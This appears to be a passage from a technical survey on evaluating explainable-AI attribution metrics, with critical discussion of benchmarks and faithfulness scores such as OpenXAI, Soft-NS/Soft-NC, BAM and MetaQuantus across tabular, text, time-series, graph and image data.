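OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark for tabular data, includes seven real datasets: German Credit, HELOC (home-equity loans), Adult Income, COMPAS (defendants on bail), Give Me Some Credit, Pima Indians Diabetes and the Framingham Heart Study. The datasets have 768 to 102,209 rows and 7 to 23 columns before encoding. For each one, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then scored six attribution methods and a random baseline on up to 1,000 test rows.

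Their main faithfulness metric without an answer key is the prediction gap on important features (PGI):

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ],

where x′ is a copy of x with noise in its top k columns and f is the predicted probability. Higher is better. A companion metric, PGU, puts the noise in the other columns, and lower is better. Both combine the results for every k, so the user doesn't have to choose one. The table gives some of the PGI scores.

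| Dataset and model | Random | Gradient | Input times Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.126 |
| Pima, logistic regression | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Framingham, logistic regression | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
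| Pima, neural network | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| Framingham, neural network | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.088 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on all four datasets, but much of this consistency comes from the removal rule. As on the earlier linear model, noise in a column changes the output in proportion to the column's weight, regardless of the column's value, which favours Gradient. Setting the columns to zero would favour Input times Gradient.

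The benchmark's comparisons with a known answer have the same bias. For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues use the model's coefficients as the correct attribution. Gradient then scores 1.0 by definition, while Input times Gradient and SHAP reach a rank correlation of only 0.29 on HELOC. These two methods estimate how much each column contributes relative to a reference, which is a different quantity from a coefficient, so their low scores don't mean they are wrong. Integrated Gradients also scores 1.0, but only because the benchmark skips the method's last step, multiplication by the distance from the reference. With that step, it would estimate the same kind of quantity as Input times Gradient.

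These results show that comparing raw scores between datasets is misleading. Gradient reproduces the order of the coefficients almost perfectly on both Adult Income and Pima, yet it beats the random reference by 0.081 on Adult Income and by 0.008 on Pima. Its score on Pima is even below the random reference's score on HELOC. The attributions are equally correct, and the scores differ only because some models' probabilities respond more strongly to noise than others.

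OpenXAI also includes SynthGauss, which generates artificial tables. It draws points in well-separated clusters and gives each cluster its own random set of relevant columns and weights, which determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate model on such data must use the relevant columns, because within a cluster no column can substitute for another. A single logistic regression can't use different weights in different clusters, and it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 90% for the neural network. Even an ideal model has to identify which cluster a row belongs to, and the columns it needs for this may not be among the relevant ones. If an evaluator sets such a column to zero, the row leaves its cluster and the prediction may change, even though the ground-truth explanation gives that column no weight.

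The stability results also need care, because the benchmark's score magnifies any randomness in the attribution method. It divides the relative change in the attribution by the change in the input, which is only about 0.00001. On a logistic regression for the artificial data, the logarithm of this score was 2.5 for Gradient, 9.1 for LIME, 9.4 for SHAP, 9.7 for SmoothGrad and 11.6 for random attributions. SmoothGrad's attributions should barely vary on such a simple model, so most of its instability is probably sampling noise. Using the same random seed for the original and perturbed inputs would remove this noise.

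### A larger study of tables

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues extended the comparison to 32 classification datasets with 4 to 1,776 columns and 748 to 76,000 rows. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (another ensemble of decision trees) on each one. They then used LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation to explain up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and another five that all three got wrong.

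The five metrics came from the Quantus toolkit. Two of them, the single-feature correlation and Selectivity (a form of deletion), measure faithfulness. Average sensitivity is like max-sensitivity but takes the mean change in the attribution instead of the largest. Complexity is the entropy of the attribution, which is high when the values are spread over many columns. The paper groups results into ten bands of the model's F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, from 50% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest band averages for the correctly classified rows, with the sign of the faithfulness scores restored so that higher is better.

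| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation (high) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Deletion (low) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (low) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity (low) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity (low) | 2.4 to 4.4 | 2.6 to 4.7 | 1.5 to 3.1 |

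Feature Ablation's high correlation is close to circular, because the method replaces one column at a time and records the change in the output, and the metric compares those changes with ones measured the same way. Pereira and colleagues recognise this and prefer deletion for judging Feature Ablation. Under deletion, the averages of the three methods differ by at most about 0.04 in any band, so the large apparent gap between them nearly disappears.

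LIME's poor result may be due more to its settings than to tabular data. OpenXAI ran it with 1,000 altered copies of each row and a kernel width of 0.75, and LIME matched the best methods on PGI. Pereira and colleagues used 200 copies and a width of 0.1, which gives almost all the weight to copies very close to the original. LIME estimates one coefficient per column, and 200 copies are too few to determine coefficients for 1,776 columns. The two studies also use different metrics and models, so a fair test would vary the LIME settings within one study.

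Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on predictive performance, but their evidence for the effect of dataset complexity is thin. It consists mostly of correlations with the number of columns, the strongest of which is 0.71, for the complexity metric. That metric's maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of columns, which is 1.4 for 4 columns and 7.5 for 1,776, so scores would rise with the number of columns even if the attributions were equally concentrated. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove this effect. The other correlations were weak to moderate, and because each band mixes different datasets and models, the published averages don't show the results for any single dataset.

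There are two reasons for caution about the exact numbers. In the lowest band, LIME's average sensitivity (0.134) is higher than its max-sensitivity (0.132), which is impossible if both come from the same altered rows, as the paper describes. Deletion scores also fall to about 0.3 in the highest band. The paper interprets this as a smaller change in the output, but by its definition a lower score means a larger change.

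### Words and grammar

The features of a text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Information is spread very unevenly over them. In one IMDb film review, the phrase "very little positive" is enough to show that the review is negative, while dozens of other words could be removed with no noticeable effect. Removing single words can mislead, because the effect of removing a word depends on which of its neighbours remain. Without "very little", for example, "positive" suggests a favourable review.

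Deleting a word shortens the text and often makes it ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the length, but this suits only models trained with such tokens, and language models that write text from left to right generally were not. Zeroing the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, keeps the length for any model but produces an input that no real text would. Another model can fill the gap with a plausible word, but this may restore the meaning, as inpainting can with images.

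Text length also affects the scores. Removing the top 10% of tokens removes 2 from a 20-token sentence and 30 from a 300-token review. If the prediction depends on only two tokens, an attribution method must rank them as the top two in the sentence but only among the top 30 in the review, which is an easier test. It therefore makes sense to report results by length, or to use fixed token counts alongside percentages.

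### Holding the amount of information constant

Some metrics for text remove words at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution, rather than in order of rank. Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan introduced two of these in 2024, soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC). Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that both favour attributions with high average values, and proposed a correction.

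Both metrics first scale the attribution so that every token i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps the token's embedding with probability sᵢ and zeroes it otherwise. Soft-NC does the reverse and keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ. The effect on the model is the Hellinger distance between its probabilities for the next token before (p) and after (p′) the change, summed over the vocabulary:

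Δ = (1/√2) · [ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)² ]^½.

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With Δ₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the metrics are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀,
Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀.

Higher values are better for both metrics. But an attribution that gives every token a high score can do well on both without identifying which tokens matter, because the first metric then keeps most of the text and the second destroys most of it. Huang and Chan measured this on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention weights. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model.

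| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random numbers ranked second of the eight methods tested on Soft-NS. Across the eight, the rank correlation between Soft-NS and the number of words kept is about 0.83, so the metric mostly measured how much text was left.

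The correction raises all the scores of an attribution to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat this for π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, average 15 random draws for each value, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

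The earlier linear model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ shows the effect. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0) have the right proportions and keep 1.4 features on average, with an expected output of 4.2. The uninformative scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) look better because they keep 3.6 features on average, with an expected output of 6.3. Setting both averages to 0.35 lowers the expected output for the uninformative scores to 2.45 and leaves it at 4.2 for the correct ones.

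The shape of the attribution can still matter after the correction. With π = 0.5, the correct scores become about (0.90, 0.64, 0.46, 0) and keep 5.3 of the output. An attribution very close to (1, 1, 0, 0) keeps 6.0, even though it barely distinguishes x₁ from x₂. A score of exactly zero stays zero at any positive power, so if half the tokens have a score of zero, no α can bring the average above 0.5. The software then has to add a small constant or leave out the targets above 0.5, and users should check which it does.

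Huang and Chan compared nine methods, including random attributions, on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used three classification datasets, IMDb, SST2 (single-sentence reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and two text-generation datasets, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. No method was clearly best on π-Soft-NS, but random attributions had the lowest average on both models, so the metric at least separates real methods from random ones.

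Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC score on both models, 0.92 on one and 0.52 on the other. The 0.92 average depends on a single dataset.

| Method | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | TellMeWhy | WikiBio | Mean | Mean without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | **0.92** | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.23 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.89 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
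| Attention weights | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | **0.57** |
| Value Zeroing | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 | **0.57** |

Soft-NC can exceed 1 when partly erasing a text changes the prediction more than erasing all of it. This evidently happened often on BoolQ, and the large values there outweigh those from the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth place. On the other model, Grad-ELLM led DeepLIFT by only 0.003, and random attributions scored 0.499, higher than both Gradient and Input × Gradient.

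Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers that Grad-ELLM combines, choosing for each dataset and model the number that scored best on these same metrics, while the rival methods mostly ran with default settings. With ordinary deletion, scored by how often the predicted label flips, Value Zeroing did best on Llama and attention weights did best on Mistral. The case for Grad-ELLM is therefore weak, but the case for controlling the amount of retained text is strong, because random numbers had nearly scored best.

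### Time steps and segments

Neighbouring values in a time series are usually similar, so deleting one removes little information and can introduce a new pattern. If a sensor reads 10 at every step, setting one reading to zero creates a sharp dip. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warned that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly, and a model trained to detect faults may respond to the dip rather than to the loss of the original reading.

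That study also tried reversing a value, or replacing it with the series maximum minus the value. In a series that runs from 0 to 10, this changes a 9 to a 1 but leaves a 5 unchanged. In a series normalised to run from −2 to 2, it changes −2 to 4, well outside the range of the data.

*An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) compared replacing single steps with replacing a whole interval around each important step. It replaced intervals with zeros, their mean, their values reversed, or their values in a different order. Using the mean erases a short oscillation but preserves a shift in level. For example, (4, 6, 5) becomes (5, 5, 5). Reordering keeps the level and range of the values and changes only their order, so it suits a model that recognises shapes.

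Replacing intervals of a time series raises the same problem that Huang and Chan found in text. If an evaluator replaces the top ten steps and one neighbour on each side of them, this alters 12 values when the ten steps are adjacent and 30 when they are widely spaced. The scattered attribution may then appear more faithful only because more of the series was replaced. Evaluators can make the comparison fair by fixing the total number of altered values or by ranking predefined segments.

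Schlegel and Keim (2023) made the most extensive comparison of replacements in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. They altered more and more of the highest-ranked values until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with 16 replacement strategies. For each combination of dataset, attribution method and strategy, they made a one-page "perturbation analysis card". It shows how many series switched class and from which class to which, how far the altered series are from the originals, and how the attribution values are distributed.

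According to Baer and colleagues, at most 60% of the series in most of these datasets changed class, whichever strategy was used. For the remaining 40% or more, a metric that counts label changes cannot show which attribution is better. A label can stay the same even when the attribution is good, because the model may have been very confident or may treat the replacement as evidence for the class it already predicted. The second case is the class effect that Baer and colleagues went on to study. A drastic replacement can also change the prediction wherever it is applied, so a changed label does not prove that the attribution is good.

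Baer and colleagues describe other studies that address parts of this problem. Simić and colleagues adapted the degradation score to give more weight to the first removals. Schlegel and colleagues added the correlation between the original and altered series to their score, so that a large effect from a small change counts for more. Turbé and colleagues included altered series in the model's training, so that the altered inputs differ less from the training data. Serramazza and colleagues averaged several replacement strategies and applied them to chunks of multivariate series.

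Averaging scores across replacement strategies protects against a single bad choice of strategy, but it can also hide that one of the strategies is bad. If a method scores 0.6 with one replacement and −0.2 with another, the average of 0.2 describes neither result. For time series, a sensible start is to compute the degradation score on segments, keep probabilities on their original scale, and report separate results for at least one replacement that erases the level and one that erases the shape.

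### Removing an edge from a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. An attribution may score the nodes, the edges or the attributes of each node, and an evaluator should remove whichever of these was scored. Deleting a bond from a ring of carbon atoms leaves a chain whose end atoms have too few bonds for a stable molecule. If the model learned only from real molecules, its output for this chain may be arbitrary. Deleting an edge from a friendship network usually leaves a realistic network, because friendships form and end.

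Graph networks add another difficulty. A node's value often depends on the average of its neighbours' values, so deleting one edge changes the weights of the others. Suppose a node has three neighbours with the values 4, 2 and 0, and the model outputs their average, 2. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with the value 0 raises the weight of each remaining neighbour from 1/3 to 1/2, which changes the output to 3.

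| Neighbour | Output drop if the edge is deleted | Output drop if the value is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 0 raises the output, so that edge counts as evidence against the prediction. If the evaluator instead keeps the edge and sets the neighbour's value to zero, the output doesn't change, because that value is already zero. Both results are correct, but only the first measures the effect of the edge. Evaluating an explanation of edges therefore requires deleting edges, preferably only when the remaining graph is one that could occur, while evaluating an explanation of node attributes requires leaving the edges in place.

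Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be used on graphs, but sufficiency is riskier. Keeping only five edges of a large network leaves fragments that look even less like the training data than the network does with those five edges removed. An evaluator can first run the model on random fragments of the same size. If the model confidently predicts one class for most of them, sufficiency scores will be biased towards explanations of that class.

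### Comparing across data types

Rankings of attribution methods don't carry over reliably between data types. The best evidence is the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, in which LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds, while the rankings of most methods changed little between image datasets. The two studies of tables show that LIME can rank near the top or at the bottom even within one data type, probably depending in part on its settings. A method that has done well on photographs is therefore worth including in a test on tables or text, but it still needs to be tested there.

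Raw scores are even less comparable than rankings, because chance variation differs between data types. For a random attribution, the single-feature correlation on one input has a standard deviation of about 1/√(d − 1), where d is the number of features, which gives 0.38 for a table with 8 columns, 0.10 for a text of 100 words and 0.04 for a series of 500 steps. A correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance on one row of the table, but on the series it would be about nine standard deviations above chance.

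Rescaling scores by the random reference and the best attainable value helps when comparing them across data types, but it doesn't make them equivalent. A score of 0.5 obtained by adding noise to a table's columns still measures the response to a different kind of damage than a 0.5 obtained by zeroing word embeddings. Anyone who tests methods on several data types should rank them within each type and compare the rankings.

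## Testing a metric against known answers

When two metrics rank the same attribution methods differently, comparing them with other metrics can't show which one is right, because several metrics can share an error. Researchers therefore build test cases where they know part of the answer in advance.

One way to test a metric is to plant the evidence in the data, so that the correct attribution is known. Most datasets with planted evidence were made to test attribution methods, but they can test metrics too. The evaluator scores the same attributions once against the planted answer and once with the metric, then checks whether the two rankings agree. Baer and colleagues ran this kind of test on time-series data and found that the rankings often conflicted.

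### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a dataset made by cutting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasting them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. BAM has 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene, so the object doesn't help predict the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

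Yang and Kim claim only that the object matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, not that they know how important each pixel is. They checked the claim by removing either the object or the scene. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
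| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

They then scored attribution methods in three ways. The *model contrast score* is the average attribution on the object for the object classifier minus the same average for the scene classifier. The *input dependence rate*, which uses only the scene classifier, is the share of images in which a region gets less attribution when the object covers it than when the scene is visible there. For the *input independence rate*, an optimiser adjusts a dog-shaped pattern until adding it to an image hardly changes the model's outputs. The rate is the share of images in which adding the pattern changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

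Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Gradient did well on the last two but had a low contrast score, so the scores rank the methods differently even though all three are designed to catch undeserved attribution. Most of the other methods failed the independence test on over 80% of the images.

Yang and Kim also varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. Removing the dog lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class contained dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when all ten did. Grad-CAM attributed less to the dog as more classes contained one, while guided backpropagation kept outlining it. An evaluator could test a faithfulness metric on the same ten classifiers by scoring a map that marks only the dog. The score should get worse as more classes contain dogs.

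### Whether the model uses the planted signal

The main objection to planted answers is that they describe the data, while a faithful attribution describes the model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this difference with a linear classifier of MNIST digits whose exact attribution they knew. They scored that attribution with Pointing Game, the share of images in which the highest attribution falls inside a box around the object. Then they changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it raised the scores of all ten classes equally. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the exact attribution's Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

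This example is less damaging than it looks, because a pixel that adds the same amount to every class score doesn't affect which class scores highest, and an attribution of the difference between two class scores would give it zero. The other experiment is harder to dismiss. Imperceptible changes to ImageNet photographs raised the accuracy of an untrained VGG-16 network from 0.1% to 99.96%. The network was relying on patterns people can't see, so a heatmap that missed the objects may have been correct.

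Accuracy checks like those for BAM address part of the objection. The object classifier does no better than guessing when the object is removed, so it must depend on something in that region, which might be the dog's ears or the sharp edge left by the pasting. It is therefore fair to test the average attribution over the region, but not to require every pixel of the dog to rank highly.

The mosaics of Fresz and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues also describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, which gives the network a separate output stage for each photograph in the mosaic. An output stage can't use the other photographs, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. However, the gradient for those photographs is exactly zero, so the Gradient method passes automatically. The altered network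 also differs from the one people would normally want to explain.

### Tables with a known rule

With artificial tables, the experimenter can write down the exact contribution of each column. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated their data from the rule

Y = β₀ + g(X₁)β₁ + … + g(Xₚ)βₚ + ε,

where g sets the shape of the effects, each β sets the strength of one effect, and ε is random noise. The true effect of column j in a given row is g(xⱼ)βⱼ. They trained neural networks on tables with 12 such columns, and for each column they correlated the attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test rows. They repeated this 200 times.

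Shapley-based methods did well, as did Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the column means as the reference. Gradient and SmoothGrad did badly. A second test used tables where only 10 of 20 columns affected Y and counted how many of those 10 ranked in the top 10 by absolute attribution in each row. Gradient was now almost perfect for linear and categorical effects, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT showed clear weaknesses.

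The term 4x₁ from the earlier linear model shows why.

| Value of x₁ | True effect | Gradient | Input times Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Gradient fails the first test because it doesn't follow the effect from row to row. Input times Gradient follows the effect exactly, but it does worse than Gradient on the second test because it ranks the model's most important column last in the middle row. Before using such a table to judge a metric, an evaluator must decide which of the two answers the metric should reproduce; for infidelity, it is the size of the effects.

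Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different references. Their results support this for additive rules, but their tables had no interactions or correlated columns, both of which can also make methods disagree.

The true effects come from the rule, and the network may not have learned them all. Koenen and Wright included effects with strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and expected the networks to learn the weak ones less accurately. If a network hasn't learned a weak effect, a faithful attribution won't show it. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) make the same point about planted answers in general in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. An evaluator can check what the network has learned by changing one column at a time and seeing whether the output changes as it would under the rule.

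### Features that help only by cancelling noise

The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data helped the model only by cancelling noise in the other four. Statisticians call such features suppressors. In a smaller example, the label s is +1 or −1. One sensor records x₁ = s + n, where n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a second sensor records only the noise, x₂ = n. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label every time. The sign of x₁ alone matches the label 84% of the time, and x₂ alone predicts it no better than guessing.

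Whether x₂ counts as informative depends on the definition. It is uncorrelated with the label, so an experimenter who checks each feature separately will leave it out of the planted answer. But removing it lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, so the experimenter will include it if the criterion is lost accuracy.

The choice can reverse the result of a validation. If s = 1 and n = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2, so the correct attribution relative to a zero reference is (3, −2).

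| Attribution | Share of absolute attribution on x₁ | Mean squared error for the two removals |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 4 |

If the planted answer includes only x₁, the attribution that is wrong about the model gets the perfect score, and a metric that correctly rates (3, −2) higher appears to fail.

In photographs, the background can act as a suppressor. To tell a dark object from a pale one in shadow, a network may estimate the lighting from the background and adjust for it. If the experimenter has marked only the object as relevant, correct attributions to the background count as errors.

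Suppressors also expose a weakness in BAM's input independence rate. For the model x₁ − x₂, adding 1 to both features leaves the output unchanged but changes the correct attribution from (3, −2) to (4, −3). A model can therefore use what was added even when its output stays the same.

Koenen and Wright's tables avoid the ambiguity because their columns are independent. But a metric that passes on such tables may still fail on photographs, where noise in neighbouring pixels is often correlated. When it is, it makes sense to score attributions against both definitions and report which features are classified differently under the two.

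### Choosing the more faithful of two explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used a test that doesn't require a complete answer. They took two explanations of the same prediction and checked whether a metric gave the better score to the more faithful one. They call the probability of this *diagnosticity*:

D(F) = P(metric F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v).

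Since nobody can be certain which of two explanations of a network is more faithful, the paper uses pairs in which u is very likely to be more faithful than v. It proves that if this probability is above 1 − ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε, apart from sampling error. Each u came from LIME, occlusion of single words, or one of two versions each of Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Each v gave every word a random number between 0 and 1.

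They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST and IMDb, which contain film reviews, and AG News) and two models (BERT and a small convolutional network). The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
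| Single-feature correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main reason to prefer them over monotonicity is that they require less computation, since monotonicity was about as accurate and had the highest score on SST with both models.

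The 8.1% in the last row is low because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie, and the definition counts a tie as a failure. It does not mean that the metric usually ranks random explanations above real ones. Suppose the label changes for 10% of the real explanations and 2% of the random ones, independently. The metric then ranks the real explanation higher in 9.8% of pairs and the random one higher in 1.8%, so it is right in 84% of the pairs that don't tie. Reporting ties separately would distinguish a metric that is often wrong from one that usually produces ties.

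The methods chosen for u can also favour certain metrics. Occlusion has the same built-in advantage on the single-feature correlation as Feature Ablation had on tabular data.

Even the best metrics preferred the random explanation in about a quarter of the pairs. This doesn't necessarily mean that random explanations are a hard enough test, because we can't tell how often the metric was wrong and how often u really was the worse explanation. If u is really better in a share q of the pairs, and the metric is right with probability a whichever is better, it will prefer u in a share qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) of the pairs. A result of 75% implies a = 0.75 if u is always better, but a = 0.92 if u is better in only 80% of the pairs.

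Random explanations *are* too easy in another respect, because a metric can distinguish them from real ones without running the model. In a long text, uniformly distributed random numbers have a sparseness (Gini index) of about 1/3. Any attribution concentrated on a few words has a higher index, so sparseness alone could reach a high diagnosticity.

A fairer test compares the real attribution with the same values in shuffled order. The linear model at (1, 1, 1, 1) allows a complete test, since (4, 2, 1, 0) has only 23 wrong orders. The correct order scores better than all 23 on deletion. On comprehensiveness with two features, it scores better than 20 and ties with three, while on sparseness it ties with all 23. Chan and colleagues suggest using a model like this, whose correct explanation is known, as the next step. However, this linear model can't show how a metric handles interactions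 between features.

Random attributions are a useful baseline even though they should be easy to beat. In Huang and Chan's 2026 experiment, they came second of eight on the Soft-NS metric, which exposed a serious flaw that any metric for text should have to avoid.

### Small and large disturbances

MetaQuantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, tests whether a metric's scores stay steady after minor changes to the input or the network's weights and move after disruptive ones. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive one changes it. For images, typical settings are random noise between −0.001 and 0.001 for minor changes and between 0 and 1 for disruptive ones. After each change, the toolkit recomputes the attributions and their scores, and it repeats this several times.

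Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the results. The first two use p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores have shifted consistently in one direction. *Steady scores* is the average p-value after minor changes, and *moving scores* is 1 minus the average p-value after disruptive ones. *Steady ranks* is the share of ranks that stay the same after minor changes. If three methods go from ranks 2, 1, 3 to 2, 3, 1, the share is 1/3. *Worse scores* is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change. The meta-consistency score (MC) is the average of all four.

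The table gives some ImageNet results with three attribution methods, averaged over the input and weight tests. The last two rows show what the formulas imply for two deliberately bad metrics, one that always returns the same number and one that returns random numbers.

| Metric | Steady scores | Moving scores | Steady ranks | Worse scores | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
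| Sparseness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing Game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Always the same number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation is almost indistinguishable from random numbers in every column. The likely reason is the sampling noise from its random subsets of pixels.

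An MC of 0.70 is better than it sounds, because even a good metric will usually get no more than about 0.875. This is because the p-values average 0.5 when a metric's scores vary only slightly and at random. The Wilcoxon test can also detect a consistent shift even when it is small. The Complexity metric kept every rank after minor changes but got only 0.20 for keeping its scores steady. With more test images, the test would detect even smaller shifts, so the result depends partly on the sample size.

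The tests for disruptive changes have a more basic problem. MetaQuantus recomputes the attributions after the change, and the new attributions may describe the disrupted model just as faithfully as the old ones described the original. On a linear model with almost any weights, Input times Gradient has a single-feature correlation of 1 when features are replaced with zero. A valid metric should therefore give it 1 before and after the change, but MetaQuantus would give such a metric an MC of 0.50, the same as a metric that always returns the same number. Scoring the original attribution on the disrupted model would be a better test, because that attribution has become wrong.

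Hedström and colleagues ran the tests on ImageNet, MNIST, FashionMNIST and a version of MNIST with digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The better metric in each category was generally the same on all four, but the results for location metrics varied more. Pointing Game barely reacted to disruptive changes on ImageNet, probably because the objects fill so much of the image that even a scattered attribution often hits them. Location metrics reacted more on the pasted digits, which have smaller boxes. In another experiment, which used only two attribution methods, four location metrics behaved similarly on a ResNet-18 and two transformers.

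### Scoring maps that mean nothing

Stassin and colleagues added three meaningless maps to the nine attribution methods in their 2023 comparison: random numbers, an edge detector, and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. None of the maps uses the network, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. None of the six faithfulness metrics did this consistently across two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, both single-pixel deletion and Selectivity gave the random map a good rank. One monotonicity metric ranked the central spot best or worst, depending on the dataset.

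For other kinds of metric, a good rank may be correct. The central spot never changes, so it should get a perfect score on max-sensitivity, and it did. Tests that replace the network's weights give better scores to attributions that change, so random numbers also score well. Surprisingly, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, another stability metric, ranked the edge detector among the best, even though small changes to an image can create new edges.

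Wang and Wang's experiments help explain why random maps do well on deletion. On ImageNet with VGG-16, removing random pixels lowered the class score faster than removing Grad-CAM's top pixels. Removing random pixels from within Grad-CAM's top region lowered it fastest. Grad-CAM's choice of region was therefore useful, but removing scattered pixels lowers the score more than removing a connected patch of the same size. An evaluator can separate the two effects by smoothing the random map until it is as coarse as the attribution it is compared with.

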